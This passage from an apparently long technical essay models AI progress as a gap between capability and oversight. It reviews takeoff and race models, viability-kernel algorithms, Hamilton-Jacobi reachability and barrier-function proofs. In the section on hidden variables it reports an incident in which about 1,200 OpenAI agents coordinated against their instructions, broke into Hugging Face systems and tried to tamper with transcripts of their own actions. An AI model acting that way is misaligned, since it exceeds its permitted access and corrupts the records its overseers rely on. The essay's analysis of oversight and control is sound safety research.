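*GATE* has explicit controls. An imaginary planner divides output between consumption and several kinds of investment, and divides computing power between training models and running them. Users can add caps on training runs or taxes on hardware. The planner maximizes the discounted value of consumption, but one could drop that objective and ask which states let the planner keep automation below some level forever. The answer would not show whether people were still in charge, because the model has no variable for oversight, harm or loss of control.

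Users of *GATE* can choose parameter values from ranges based on published estimates, but Epoch AI describes several key parameters as highly uncertain. Its *Impact Report 2025* still lists calibration with real-world data as future work, so *GATE* has no forecasting record. The model also leaves out AI's effect on research outside AI, partly because including it would often produce growth that becomes infinite in finite time.

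The same difficulty is central to models of takeoff, the period in which AI speeds up its own development. Chan and colleagues use a single state variable, software quality A. Once AI does all the research, the amount of research labour is proportional to A, and

A′ = cA^(1 + λ − β),

where λ is the return to extra research labour and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Their central values are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so the exponent is 1.39. Each doubling of A then takes about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster in roughly 17 months. The equation reaches infinity soon afterwards, which Chan and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has broken down.

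This equation violates the growth condition. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the infinity depends on an assumption about the generation time, which is how long each cycle of AI building better AI takes. If that time cannot shrink towards zero, progress can be faster than exponential but never infinite at a finite date. Training runs and experiments take time, which makes a true infinity less likely. Ord also gives the example A′ = A log A, which violates the growth condition even though A stays finite at every date. Substituting a = log A gives a′ = a, which satisfies the condition, so a modeller can sometimes fix a violation by changing variables.

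An upper limit on A itself would also solve the problem, because a path that stays below the limit cannot become infinite. A limit on the gap between capability and oversight would not solve it, because both could become infinite while the gap stayed small.

To add the feedback to the gap model, suppose oversight stands still and g measures capability on a logarithmic scale. Chan and colleagues' equation then makes r rise at the rate 0.39r² by default, so r′ = 0.39r² + u. At r = 1, the largest gap from which full braking can keep the world within the limit falls from 9 to about 8.1. Once r exceeds about 1.13, even full braking cannot stop r from rising, so no gap is small enough to be safe. In the original model, a fast-growing society could always survive if it started far enough from the limit.

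Nobody knows whether the feedback is that strong. Progress accelerates only if λ/β is above 1. Estimates from the history of three fields of AI research give 90% ranges for this ratio of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of these ranges include values below 1, at which progress would fade. Tom Davidson's earlier takeoff model (2023) has a similar weakness. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the model's output depends mainly on the rate and ceiling of research automation, and both are uncertain.

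Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, come closer to what a viability analyst needs, because they add oversight S and a control θ, the share of AI labour that works on oversight:

A′ = cA^(1−β)((1 − θ)kA)^λ

S′ = c_S S^(1−β_S)(θkA)^(λ_S)

If λ_S − β_S is smaller than λ − β, the ratio S/A falls to zero under any constant θ, even 99%. The gap between capability and oversight on a logarithmic scale then eventually exceeds any limit, though a larger θ can delay this. The problem is the constant rule, not the available controls. A planner who could raise θ to 1 would stop A immediately, and every acceptable state would be survivable. Li and colleagues recommend measuring λ_S and β_S, and present their numerical results as illustrations, not forecasts.

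Some takeoff models make dated predictions. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the group judged that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) had already put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous version had. Outside forecasters at FutureSearch had expected slower progress from the start. After a year, they found many of the scenario's details uncomfortably close to reality and began revising their own forecasts.

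Simpler models don't remove the uncertainty. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its median date for almost complete automation of AI research is late 2032 if current trends in computing power and algorithms continue. If events match such a model's forecasts, that would support its account of the default path. It would be much weaker evidence about the effect of controls meant to slow AI development, because no government or group of companies has yet applied them strongly enough to test that effect.

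### Race models

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents the published model most similar to the gap model. Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 and 1, while a safety threshold advances at a constant speed between those values. The gap is the leading firm's capability minus the threshold. Disaster is possible only when the gap is positive, and its probability per unit of time then rises with the gap.

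The controls are explicit, and firms can stop instantly, which they cannot do in the gap model. A single authority in charge of both could therefore keep the gap below any chosen limit from any starting point below it. All the danger comes from the firms' incentives. Whether the firms race, hold back or could do either depends on how severe the risk is, how fast safety advances and how profits respond. Fudenberg and Koh derive these conditions mathematically but do not estimate the parameters for real companies.

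Fudenberg and Koh also show that a rule that looks sensible may not determine what happens. Suppose each firm races except when its capability exactly equals the threshold, where it matches the threshold's speed. A firm that reaches the threshold might follow it or race straight through, because a rule that applies for only an instant has no effect on the path. They allow any average of the speeds that the rule prescribes nearby, which guarantees that a path exists. They then value the rule by the best such path, but a safety analyst would have to judge it by the worst.

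Race models tend to treat oversight crudely. Fudenberg and Koh take its speed as given, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes a fixed rate of safety learning that is the same for both players. Nobody in these models can choose to speed up oversight, although faster oversight is one of the main things policy might hope to achieve. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) computes a race numerically over a calibrated takeoff period, but holds the shares of research effort constant.

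Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave in such races by pairing 338 participants who repeatedly chose between safe progress and faster, unsafe progress. Unsafe choices raised a player's own chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but found no significant difference between 60% and 90%. Unplanned analyses suggested that people responded more to their rival's last move and to falling behind than to the maximum risk. Volunteers in a game may behave differently from the heads of AI companies, but the experiment gives little support for assuming in a model that higher risk automatically slows a race.

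The model in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) bars AI from making irreversible decisions or directly controlling critical resources, and caps how fast it can expand its own powers. Shu and Wei claim that these limits keep humans in control at all times. The proof has a gap, because powers that grow by a small fixed amount each year can stay under the cap and still eventually exceed any level.

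### When people respond to the policy

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that statistical models of the economy do not reliably predict the effects of new policies. Their parameters summarize how people behaved under the old policy. People change their behaviour when the policy changes, so a model that fits decades of data can still mispredict the first year under a new policy.

Models of AI progress are a clear example. The estimates of λ/β come from years in which computing power grew rapidly alongside the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues point out that some apparent software progress may have depended on that growth, so the ratio would be lower if computing power grew slowly. A cap on computing power, one of the most discussed brakes, would then lower the ratio used to predict its effect, and the model would underestimate that effect. A cap on pretraining loss would probably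 shift effort into reinforcement learning, so a model that leaves out the shift would overestimate the cap's effect.

Companies may also react before a policy starts. Suppose a government announces that full braking will begin in a year, and companies spend that year accelerating at the maximum rate, u = 0.5. Over the year, growth rises from r to r + 0.5 and the gap rises by r + 0.25. The gap eventually peaks at g + r + 0.25 + (r + 0.5)².

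| Yearly growth r at the announcement | Highest g saved if brakes work at once | After a year of unchanged growth | After a year of deliberate acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | −5.5 |

A negative value means that oversight must still be ahead of AI when the government makes the announcement. At r = 2, the labs' reaction accounts for more of this required lead than the delay itself does. The announcement could instead slow the labs down if investors expected strict limits and withdrew their money early. Data from a world without the policy cannot show which reaction to expect.

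One remedy is to model the companies' decisions directly, as race models do, so that their behaviour changes when the rules change. This requires assumptions about the companies' motives instead of assumptions about growth. Another remedy is to treat their reaction to the rules as a disturbance, which avoids having to predict it but shrinks the survivable set.

### Missing and hidden variables

A model of society and AI will probably need new variables over time, whereas a lake model can keep the same two for decades. *GATE* assumes a fixed set of tasks for AI to automate, although earlier technologies created new kinds of work. A capability model built around pretraining alone would have missed most of the later gains from reinforcement learning. When a new variable starts to matter, the old survivable set no longer describes the actual system, and nothing in the proof would show this.

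Human expertise could become such a variable. Chan and colleagues warn that people who take less part in AI research may lose the knowledge they need to find and fix problems. If this halved the strength of the brakes in the gap model, from 0.5 to 0.25, the peak would become g + 2r², and at r = 2 the highest survivable gap would fall from 6 to 2. The change would not appear in g or r, so the modeller would have to add the strength of the brakes to the state and find a way to measure it.

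Even known variables are hard to observe. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap as the oversight that AI research needs minus the oversight it actually gets. A company's capacity for oversight is easier to measure than the oversight it achieves, but the two can differ because the company may leave good monitoring tools unused to save time or money. Much of the relevant data exists only inside the companies. AI systems may also interfere with the records. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated with one another, although they were meant to work separately on security tests. The agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with transcripts of their own actions.

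Engineers often work with systems they can only partly observe, and *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) recommends their methods for AI. A Kalman filter, for example, estimates a system's state by combining noisy measurements with a model's predictions. Errors in the model carry over into the estimate, so an unnoticed change in companies' behaviour would distort both the forecast and the estimate of society's current state.

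Errors in measuring growth force a cautious society to brake especially early. Suppose its readings in the gap model could be wrong by 1 unit for g and by 0.5 for r. If the reading for r is 2, true growth could be 2.5, and society has to begin full braking when the reading for g reaches 2.75 instead of 6. The error in r accounts for 2.25 units of this 3.25-unit reduction.

Acceleration is even harder to detect in time. Li and colleagues imagine an ideal observer who sees every software improvement, knows their initial rate, and must judge with a 5% error rate whether growth is steady or explosive. If each improvement adds 1%, the observer needs to see 130 improvements, which takes 6.6 months on average and leaves about 10 months before the model's explosion date. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs only 9, but they take about 17 months and leave less than 2. Brakes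 that take a year to work would come too late in both cases.

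## Computing the survivable set

Algebra was enough to find the gap model's survivable set because full braking is clearly the best response to a growing gap. In a model with several variables and competing policies, the best response can differ from state to state, and a policy that keeps one variable within its limit may push another past its own. Researchers usually use a computer to find the survivable set of such a model.

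### Deleting the doomed states

The standard method is an algorithm that Patrick Saint-Pierre, a co-author of *Viability Theory*, published in *Approximation of the viability kernel* (1994). It begins with every acceptable state and deletes the ones that turn out to be doomed:

1. Cover the acceptable set with a grid of points, and choose a time step and a finite list of controls.
2. For each point and each control, compute where the system will be one step later.
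3. Delete every point from which no control leads to a remaining point.
4. Repeat step 3 until a round deletes nothing.

One round is rarely enough, because a state may lead only to states that the same round deletes. Take a version of the gap model with one-year steps, in which g gains r and then r changes by −0.5, 0 or 0.5. At r = 2 the gap grows by 2 in the first year whatever policy does, so the first round deletes every such state with g above 8. The state with g = 8 and r = 2 survives this round because it can lead to g = 10 and r = 1.5, which is still acceptable. But the first round also deletes the state with g = 10 and r = 1.5, so the second round deletes the one with g = 8 and r = 2.

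The table gives the highest gap that remains after each round.

| Round | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 9 | 8.5 | 8 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7 | 5 |

After two rounds, the remaining states are those from which society can stay within the limit for at least two years, and each further round adds a year. Stopping early therefore leaves in some states from which society must eventually break the limit. Once a round deletes nothing, society can move from every remaining state to another remaining state, so it can stay among them for ever. Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues (2018), in *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models*, use this fact to find exact kernels for two-species fisheries with minimum stocks and minimum catches. If both species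 could at least hold steady at the minimum stocks while boats took the minimum catches, a single round removes every state from which the fishery can't keep meeting those minimums. They apply the result to hake and anchovy off Peru.

For r = 2, the yearly calculation gives a limit of 5 instead of the exact 6, because it applies the growth rate from the start of each year to the whole year, while braking lowers growth during the year. Monthly steps would give about 5.9.

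The finished set also shows which controls are safe, namely those that lead to a state still in the set. In the yearly model, a society at r = 2 and g = 5 must brake fully. At r = 2 and g = 3, it could leave growth unchanged for another year, but it couldn't accelerate.

### Errors from the grid

In the yearly gap model, every step lands exactly on a grid point if the points are half a unit apart, but in most models steps land between grid points. Saint-Pierre's algorithm therefore keeps a state if any remaining grid point is close enough to where that state leads in one step. The permitted distance allows for the grid spacing and the error of the time step.

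Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre had already proved in *An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Hoelderian Case* (1993) that such approximations converge, first for discrete time steps and then for finite sets of points. But Kittel, Koch and colleagues point out in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (2017) that the algorithm approaches the kernel from outside. On any actual grid, its result generally includes some doomed states.

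A small allowance can have a large effect because the algorithm applies it at every step. With half a unit of leeway in g, the highest remaining gap at r = 2 is 7 instead of 5, so the computed set includes the doomed state g = 7 and r = 2. Because the computed set is an outer approximation, any state outside it is doomed, but a state inside it may be doomed too.

Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, correct for the grid by working with whole cells instead of points. For each cell and control, their algorithm computes a region containing every state the system could reach in one step. It uses these regions to compute a lower and an upper bound on how far the system can stay from failure. A positive lower bound proves that every state in the cell is safe. If the list of controls is finite,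 a negative upper bound proves that failure is unavoidable from every state in the cell. The algorithm splits the undecided cells and repeats the computation. Its guarantees hold at any grid resolution, but they require a known limit on how much the dynamics can magnify small differences between states. Tabbara and colleagues tested the algorithm on systems with up to five variables.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

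A second family of methods, called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, gives each state a safety margin instead of a yes or no. Let ℓ(x) be positive inside the acceptable set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. In the gap model, ℓ is simply 10 − g. The value of a state x is

V(x) = max over u(·) of [ min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(x(t)) ],

which is the smallest margin the system will ever have if policy does as well as possible. The survivable set contains the states where V(x) is at least zero. For positive r in the gap model, V = 10 − g − r². At r = 2 this is 0 for g = 6 and −1 for g = 7, so the second society will overshoot the limit by at least one unit.

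*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes the version with disturbances as a game in which the controller acts to raise the smallest margin and the disturbance acts to lower it. The guaranteed survivable set is then the set of states where V is at least zero.

A solver works backwards from a final time on a grid, using a partial differential equation that links the values of neighbouring states, so it doesn't have to try every sequence of controls. According to Tabbara and colleagues, the usual solvers become exact only as the grid spacing shrinks to zero, so on a finite grid they too can misclassify states.

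Most applications also stop at a finite horizon. At g = 7 and r = 2, the best achievable minimum margin over the next two years is exactly 0, so a two-year calculation wrongly classifies this state as survivable. The value falls to −0.75 with a three-year horizon and to −1 with a horizon of four years or more. A finite-horizon result supports a claim about all future time only if there is also proof that extending the horizon would not change the result.

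### A model of climate, output and renewable energy

Kittel and colleagues applied Saint-Pierre's algorithm to a small model of the world economy and climate. Its state has three variables. A is the carbon in the atmosphere above the pre-industrial level, in gigatonnes (GtC). Y is yearly world output in dollars. S is the world's knowledge of how to produce renewable energy, which the model measures by past production in gigajoules (GJ). They change according to

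A′ = E − A/50

Y′ = (β − θA)Y

S′ = R − S/50.

Emissions E add to the carbon stock A, while oceans, plants and soil absorb carbon over about 50 years. Output grows at a basic rate β of 3% a year, less climate damage θA, where θ is 8.57 × 10⁻⁵. Growth therefore stops when A reaches 350 GtC, which the model equates with 2 °C of warming. Renewable production R adds knowledge, which fades over about 50 years.

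The economy needs Y/ε of energy a year, where ε is 147 dollars per GJ. Fossil fuels supply a share Γ of it, and renewables supply the rest:

Γ = 1/(1 + (S/σ)²), E = ΓY/(εφ), R = (1 − Γ)Y/ε.

The constant φ is 4.7 × 10¹⁰ GJ of fossil energy per GtC emitted. The constant σ is 4 × 10¹² GJ, the level of knowledge at which renewables cost the same as fossil fuels and the two have equal shares. In the model, using more renewables makes them cheaper, which creates a feedback.

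The acceptable set contains the states in which excess carbon is at most 345 GtC and output is at least 4 × 10¹³ dollars a year. The carbon limit corresponds to 450 parts per million, the upper end of the zone of uncertainty for the planetary boundary on atmospheric carbon. The output limit is roughly the level in 2000.

Without any policy, the model can end in two ways. If renewable knowledge takes off, fossil fuels disappear and output grows without limit. Otherwise the economy stays on fossil fuels and settles at an output of 48 trillion dollars and 350 GtC, just over the carbon limit.

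Society has two policies, which it can combine or switch on and off. The low-growth policy halves β to 1.5%. The energy policy taxes fossil fuels or subsidizes renewables, and lowers σ to 2.83 × 10¹² GJ. Permanent low growth would bring a fossil economy down to 175 GtC, but it would also shrink the economy to 24 trillion dollars, well below the floor. Rapid switching between normal and low growth has the same effect as holding β at a value in between. With β at 2.7%, the economy settles at 315 GtC and about 44 trillion dollars, which satisfies both limits.

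Saint-Pierre's algorithm needs a bounded set of states, but output in this model can grow without limit. Kittel and colleagues therefore replaced each variable x with x/(c + x), where c is its estimated present value, so that every variable lies between 0 and 1. They also rescaled time so that all states move at about the same speed. This does not affect survivability, which depends on where a path goes, not how fast.

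The survivable set can be divided into four regions, according to how much policy society needs and whether that policy can ever end. The safest region is the *shelter*, where society stays within the limits forever without any policy.

| Region | Can society stay within the limits for ever? | Can it reach the shelter? |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | Yes, without any policy | It is already there |
| Glade | Yes | Yes, without crossing a limit |
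| Lake | Yes, but only with policy for ever | Only by crossing a limit |
| Backwater | Yes, but only with policy for ever | No |

The gap model has only a shelter and a glade. The shelter contains the acceptable states where the gap is not growing, and full braking leads from the glade to the shelter.

Kittel and colleagues estimated the state of the world in 2015 as 240 GtC of excess carbon, 70 trillion dollars of output and 5 × 10¹¹ GJ of renewable knowledge. The algorithm places this state in a *time-limited lake*, where society cannot stay for ever. Society could restrain growth permanently and move into the backwater, or promote renewables and eventually reach the shelter. No combination of the two policies reaches the shelter without crossing the carbon limit. If society waits too long to choose, it loses one of the options.

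In the equations, emissions at the 2015 state are about 10 GtC a year and natural absorption is 4.8, so at that pace excess carbon would reach the limit in about twenty years. Renewable production adds 7.3 billion GJ of knowledge a year, but 10 billion fades, so knowledge shrinks. With the energy policy, production adds 14.4 billion and knowledge grows, but not fast enough to displace fossil fuels before carbon reaches the limit. Staying within the limits is also expensive, since 44 trillion dollars is more than a third below 2015 output.

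A society might face a similar choice over AI if it could keep its systems under control only through permanent restrictions, and had to go through a dangerous period to reach systems that are safe without them. This situation is a lake only if society can come back after crossing the limit. If the harm were irreversible, society could not reach the shelter, and the situation would be a backwater.

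Kittel and colleagues compute a *capture basin* to find out whether a society that has left the acceptable set can return. A capture basin is the set of states from which some choice of controls reaches a target in finite time. They call a state a *trench* if no choice of controls leads from it back to the acceptable set. The gap model has no trenches, because full braking eventually brings any gap back below 10.

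The regions change when the policies become stronger or weaker. As Kittel and colleagues raised the low-growth rate from 1.5% towards the normal 3%, the backwater shrank and disappeared at about 2.95%. Above that rate, even the most restrained fossil economy settles above the carbon limit. Society can then repeatedly return within the limits but can't stay there, and they call such a region an *eddy*. In the grid calculation, the change occurs at about 2.8%, which gives a rough idea of the grid error.

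The backwater is also smaller if the strongest available policy is 2.7% instead of 1.5%. A 2.7% policy is enough to stay within the limits once the economy has settled, but stronger restraint matters earlier, when the economy is approaching the carbon limit too fast. The glade is only a thin layer under the original energy policy. Strengthening that policy greatly enlarges the glade, so society can reach the shelter from many more starting points without crossing a limit.

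The estimate of where the present state lies is much less reliable than the description of the regions. Kittel and colleagues halved their estimate of renewable knowledge to be cautious. They had no reliable source for how quickly knowledge fades, so they guessed that it fades over the length of a working life. The model also has no detailed carbon cycle, and warming follows carbon immediately in it. They present the model as a first example of the method.

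### What computation cannot do

The number of points in a grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values per variable, two variables need 10,000 points, three need a million and ten need 10²⁰. At one byte per point, the ten-variable grid would fill 100 million terabytes.

Delays make the computation especially large. Suppose policy in the gap model sets u to one of three values each month, and each order takes effect a year later. The state then has to include twelve pending orders, which have 3¹² = 531,441 possible combinations, so a grid of 10,000 points grows to about 5.3 billion.

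Sometimes a better choice of variables avoids the problem. In one test by Givens and colleagues, two aircraft have six coordinates between them, but a collision depends only on their relative position (two numbers) and relative heading (one). The gap model similarly tracks the difference between capability and oversight instead of each one. This works only if nothing else about capability or oversight affects how the gap changes. For example, if AI began to speed up its own development at a certain level of capability, the model would have to track capability as well.

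Another way to save effort is to estimate the size of the survivable set without mapping it. In *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems*, Hellmann, Schultz and colleagues (2015) draw random starting states, simulate each one and count how many stay within the limits. In the gap model, 70% of starting states survive under permanent full braking if they are spread evenly over gaps from 0 to 10 and growth rates from 0 to 3. A sample of 10,000 would estimate this share to within about one percentage point, and a model with a hundred variables would need no more samples for the same precision. But the method tests only one control rule at a time. If policy never braked, almost none of the same states would survive. A low share may therefore result from a bad rule, even when a better rule would keep many of the states within the limits.

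Some limits would remain even with unlimited memory. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1995 result that exact safety is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which combine continuous change with sudden switches. No algorithm can correctly decide every such case, because these systems can imitate any computer program, and no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will ever stop. A detailed model of a society that runs on software could easily be this general. Safety can still be decided for some particular models, as the gap model shows.

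Survival is also harder to prove than doom. Under the technical conditions described earlier, every doomed state fails within a finite time, so a long enough calculation can prove that it is doomed. A survivable state never fails, but passing a thousand rounds does not guarantee that a state will pass the next. Proving survival requires a set inside the acceptable set that contains the present state and that the system can provably stay in. This set need not be the whole kernel because, as Ocaña Anaya and colleagues note, any controlled invariant set inside the acceptable set is an inner approximation of the kernel.

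Kresse and colleagues reduce computation by studying only the states a particular controller would reach. Their program follows those states forward in time and, when it finds a possible failure, works backwards to the last point where a different action would have avoided it. If the set of reachable states stops growing without touching the unsafe region, the controller is safe forever under the assumed dynamics. If the search fails, the program returns "unknown", because its approximations may be too coarse to prove that a safe controller is safe. Kresse and colleagues used this method to repair controllers for three simulated tasks.

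### Learned approximations

Since 2021, researchers have also trained neural networks to estimate the Hamilton-Jacobi value V. The network takes a state as input and returns a margin, which avoids storing a grid. Training measures how far the network's output violates the equation for V at random points and adjusts the network to reduce the error. This makes much larger problems feasible, but the network is never exactly right, and a small error near the boundary can make a doomed state look safe.

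The standard training method, DeepReach, penalizes errors in both directions equally. Givens and colleagues mainly penalize errors that make a state look too safe, and add a small safety margin. In the six-coordinate aircraft problem, this cut the rate of unsafe states that the network classed as safe from 1.23% to 0.06%. The rate of safe states classed as unsafe rose from 0.32% to 0.65%, which is a reasonable trade-off.

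They also tested the networks in simulated flight. A simple autopilot flew one aircraft straight ahead until the network classified the state as unsafe, and then the network's evasive manoeuvre took over. All flights began in states that a reliable grid solution had shown to be safe, so a perfect solution would have prevented every collision. Against the more skilful of two simulated pursuers, 16% of flights ended in collision without the network, 9.8% with DeepReach and 7.8% with the new method. The new method comes with a proof that its unsafe set contains every truly unsafe state, but the proof applies to the exact solution of the modified equation, which the trained network only approximates.

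Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, handled a problem with 80 variables by training a neural network over short time windows, working backwards from the final time. The network accepted 2.1% of the states it should have rejected. They could measure this error rate only because the problem splits into smaller ones with known solutions, and a model of a society probably wouldn't split that way.

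For a drone with 13 state variables flying through a gate, there was no exact solution to compare with the learned set. Random simulations were used instead to certify a slightly reduced version of the set, which covered 3.65% of all states. At most 1% of the states in it lead to failure, with a one in ten billion chance that this bound is wrong. Neither rival method produced a set that passed this test. But the certificate covers states drawn at random over a fixed horizon. A society has only one present state, which could be among the 1%, and it needs to survive beyond the horizon.

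Finding a plausible set is still much easier than proving it correct. *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations* (Gim, Yang and Kim, 2026) studies systems with random disturbances and certifies a complete solution for a game with one state variable. For problems with three, four and ten variables, it shows only that neural networks can produce candidates, which it checks against reference solutions and simulations.

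Reinforcement learning can also produce a cautious policy without computing the kernel. Massiani and colleagues found that a bonus for varied actions makes a learned policy avoid states with few safe options. In a small grid world with a cliff, a larger bonus moved the agent's usual path further from the edge, which made its route to the goal longer. The policy was more robust to random errors in its actions, but this kind of training doesn't identify the states from which failure can no longer be avoided.

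All these calculations except the last require the dynamics or a simulator in advance. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, start from a definition of failure and some initial data, and learn a model of the dynamics. Their program trains a safety policy to avoid both failures and states where the model's predictions are uncertain. As it gathers more data, the region of reliable predictions grows and the policy becomes less restrictive.

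On a simulated cart balancing a pole and a simulated walking robot, this reduced failures during training by at least a factor of 100 compared with established methods. Eisele and colleagues aim only for a high probability of safety over a finite period, because random disturbances of unlimited size make a permanent guarantee impossible. This safety carries over to the real system only where the learned model is accurate. Their program improves its model by trying new actions near the edge of what it can predict. That is reasonable when training a simulated robot, but it would be dangerous to use the same approach to find out how much AI a society can control.

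## Proving safety with barrier functions

Proving survival requires only one controlled invariant set around the present state, not the whole survivable set. A barrier function describes such a set with a formula. It reduces a claim about all future time to an inequality that a person or computer can check state by state.

### Nagumo's condition as a formula

Let h be a function of the state that is positive inside a set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. As the system moves, h changes at the rate

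h′ = ∇h(x) · f(x, u),

where the gradient ∇h lists how fast h changes with each state variable. Nagumo's condition, that the velocity must not point outward anywhere on the boundary, then becomes

h′ ≥ 0 wherever h = 0.

To leave the set, the system has to pass through h = 0 to a negative value of h. If h′ is strictly positive on the boundary, this cannot happen, because h rises whenever it reaches zero. If h′ can be exactly zero there, the theorem also requires that each starting state has only one future and that the gradient of h is not zero on the boundary.

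Without the requirement on the gradient, an unsafe system can pass the test. Suppose x grows steadily, with x′ = 1, and the set is x ≤ 0. The function h = −x³ describes this set, and its rate of change is −3x², which is zero at the boundary x = 0. The inequality therefore holds there, even though x leaves the set. The function h = −x describes the same set but has a nonzero gradient at the boundary. Its rate of change is −1, so it correctly fails the test.

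Mathematicians rediscovered Nagumo's theorem around 1970. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) reports that engineers apparently rediscovered it again in the 2000s, when they introduced barrier certificates to verify systems that mix continuous change with sudden switches.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate applies to a system whose rule for the controls is already fixed. The analyst names a set of starting states and a set of unsafe states, and looks for a function B with three properties:

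- B(x) ≤ 0 in every starting state
- B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state
- B′(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

B has the opposite sign convention to h. Along any path from a starting state to an unsafe state, B would have to rise through zero, but B is falling wherever it equals zero, so no such path exists.

In *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004) wrote the last condition as B′ ≤ 0 instead of B′ < 0. B = x³ is a counterexample to the theorem as printed, because it satisfies all the conditions even though x moves from −1 to an unsafe state at 1. Requiring B′ < 0 fixes the problem.

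Prajna and Jadbabaie also give a stronger version that avoids it, in which B′ ≤ 0 must hold everywhere, not just where B is zero. B then never rises, so it can't go from zero or below to a positive value. Fewer functions meet this requirement, but any weighted average of two that do also meets it. The set of certificates is therefore convex, which makes it much easier to search by computer.

In the gap model, suppose policy brakes fully while the gap is growing and then holds it steady. Society may start anywhere with g at most 5 and r between 0 and 2. Take

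B = g + r² − 10.

The largest starting value of B is 5 + 4 − 10 = −1. In every unsafe state g exceeds 10, so B is positive. B changes at the rate r(1 + 2u), which is zero under full braking and once growth has stopped. B therefore never rises, so these few lines of algebra prove that the gap stays at or below 10 for all future time, from infinitely many starting states.

The method also works for systems that jump. Prajna and Jadbabaie use a separate function for each mode of the system and require B to stay at or below zero after every switch. Suppose a single research breakthrough could suddenly raise the gap by one unit. B is g + r² − 9 before the breakthrough and g + r² − 10 after it. The jump adds one to g, but the second function subtracts one more than the first, so a society with B ≤ 0 before the jump still has B ≤ 0 after it. Allowing for the breakthrough lowers the highest safe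 gap before it happens from 6 to 5 at r = 2.

If disturbances act on the system, the inequality for B′ must hold for every disturbance in the stated range. For systems with random behaviour, *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* replaces the guarantee with an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

### Control barrier functions

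A barrier certificate shows that one particular rule is safe, but policymakers would rather know how much freedom they have in each state. An early way to find out was to allow any control that keeps h from falling, so that h′ ≥ 0 everywhere. Ames and colleagues point out that this is stronger than necessary. In the gap model, with

h = 10 − g − r² and h′ = −r(1 + 2u),

it would require full braking whenever the gap was growing at all, even if oversight were a hundred units ahead of AI.

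The version now in use comes from a line of work that includes *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016). It lets h fall, but more and more slowly as h approaches zero. A function h is a control barrier function if every state in the set has an available control u for which

h′(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the boundary this is just Nagumo's condition. The simplest choice is α(h) = h, which gives h′ ≥ −h, a condition that Ames and colleagues trace to viability theory.

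If h′ ≥ −h, then h·eᵗ never decreases, because its derivative is (h′ + h)eᵗ, which is never negative. So h(t) is at least h(0)e⁻ᵗ. A society that starts with a positive margin may lose up to 63% of its remaining margin each year, but the margin stays positive. If the society starts on the boundary, it stays in the set by Nagumo's theorem.

For positive r in the gap model, the condition h′ ≥ −h becomes

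u ≤ (10 − g − r² − r)/(2r).

At r = 2 the right-hand side is 1 − g/4.

| Gap g at r = 2 | Margin h | Condition on u | What policy may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | u ≤ 0.5 | Anything available |
| 4 | 2 | u ≤ 0 | Hold growth steady or brake |
| 5 | 1 | u ≤ −0.25 | Brake at half strength or more |
| 6 | 0 | u ≤ −0.5 | Brake fully |
| 7 | −1 | u ≤ −0.75 | No available control is enough |

The condition is stricter than is necessary for survival. At g = 5, society could leave growth unchanged for another six months and still stop in time. By giving up that option, society can brake gradually instead of having to go from no braking to full braking at the last moment.

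Policymakers can adjust this trade-off through α. Under h′ ≥ −4h, every control is allowed at g = 5, and policy has to stop growth from speeding up only once g reaches 5.5. Changing α affects how late and how hard society restrains growth, but not which states are safe. Because institutions act slowly, a small multiple of h seems wiser than a large one.

Because this h contains r², it can wrongly be negative when the gap is shrinking rapidly. At g = 9 and r = −2, for example, h = −3 even though the gap is moving away from the limit. Replacing negative values of r with zero corrects this, and the set where h ≥ 0 is then exactly the survivable set.

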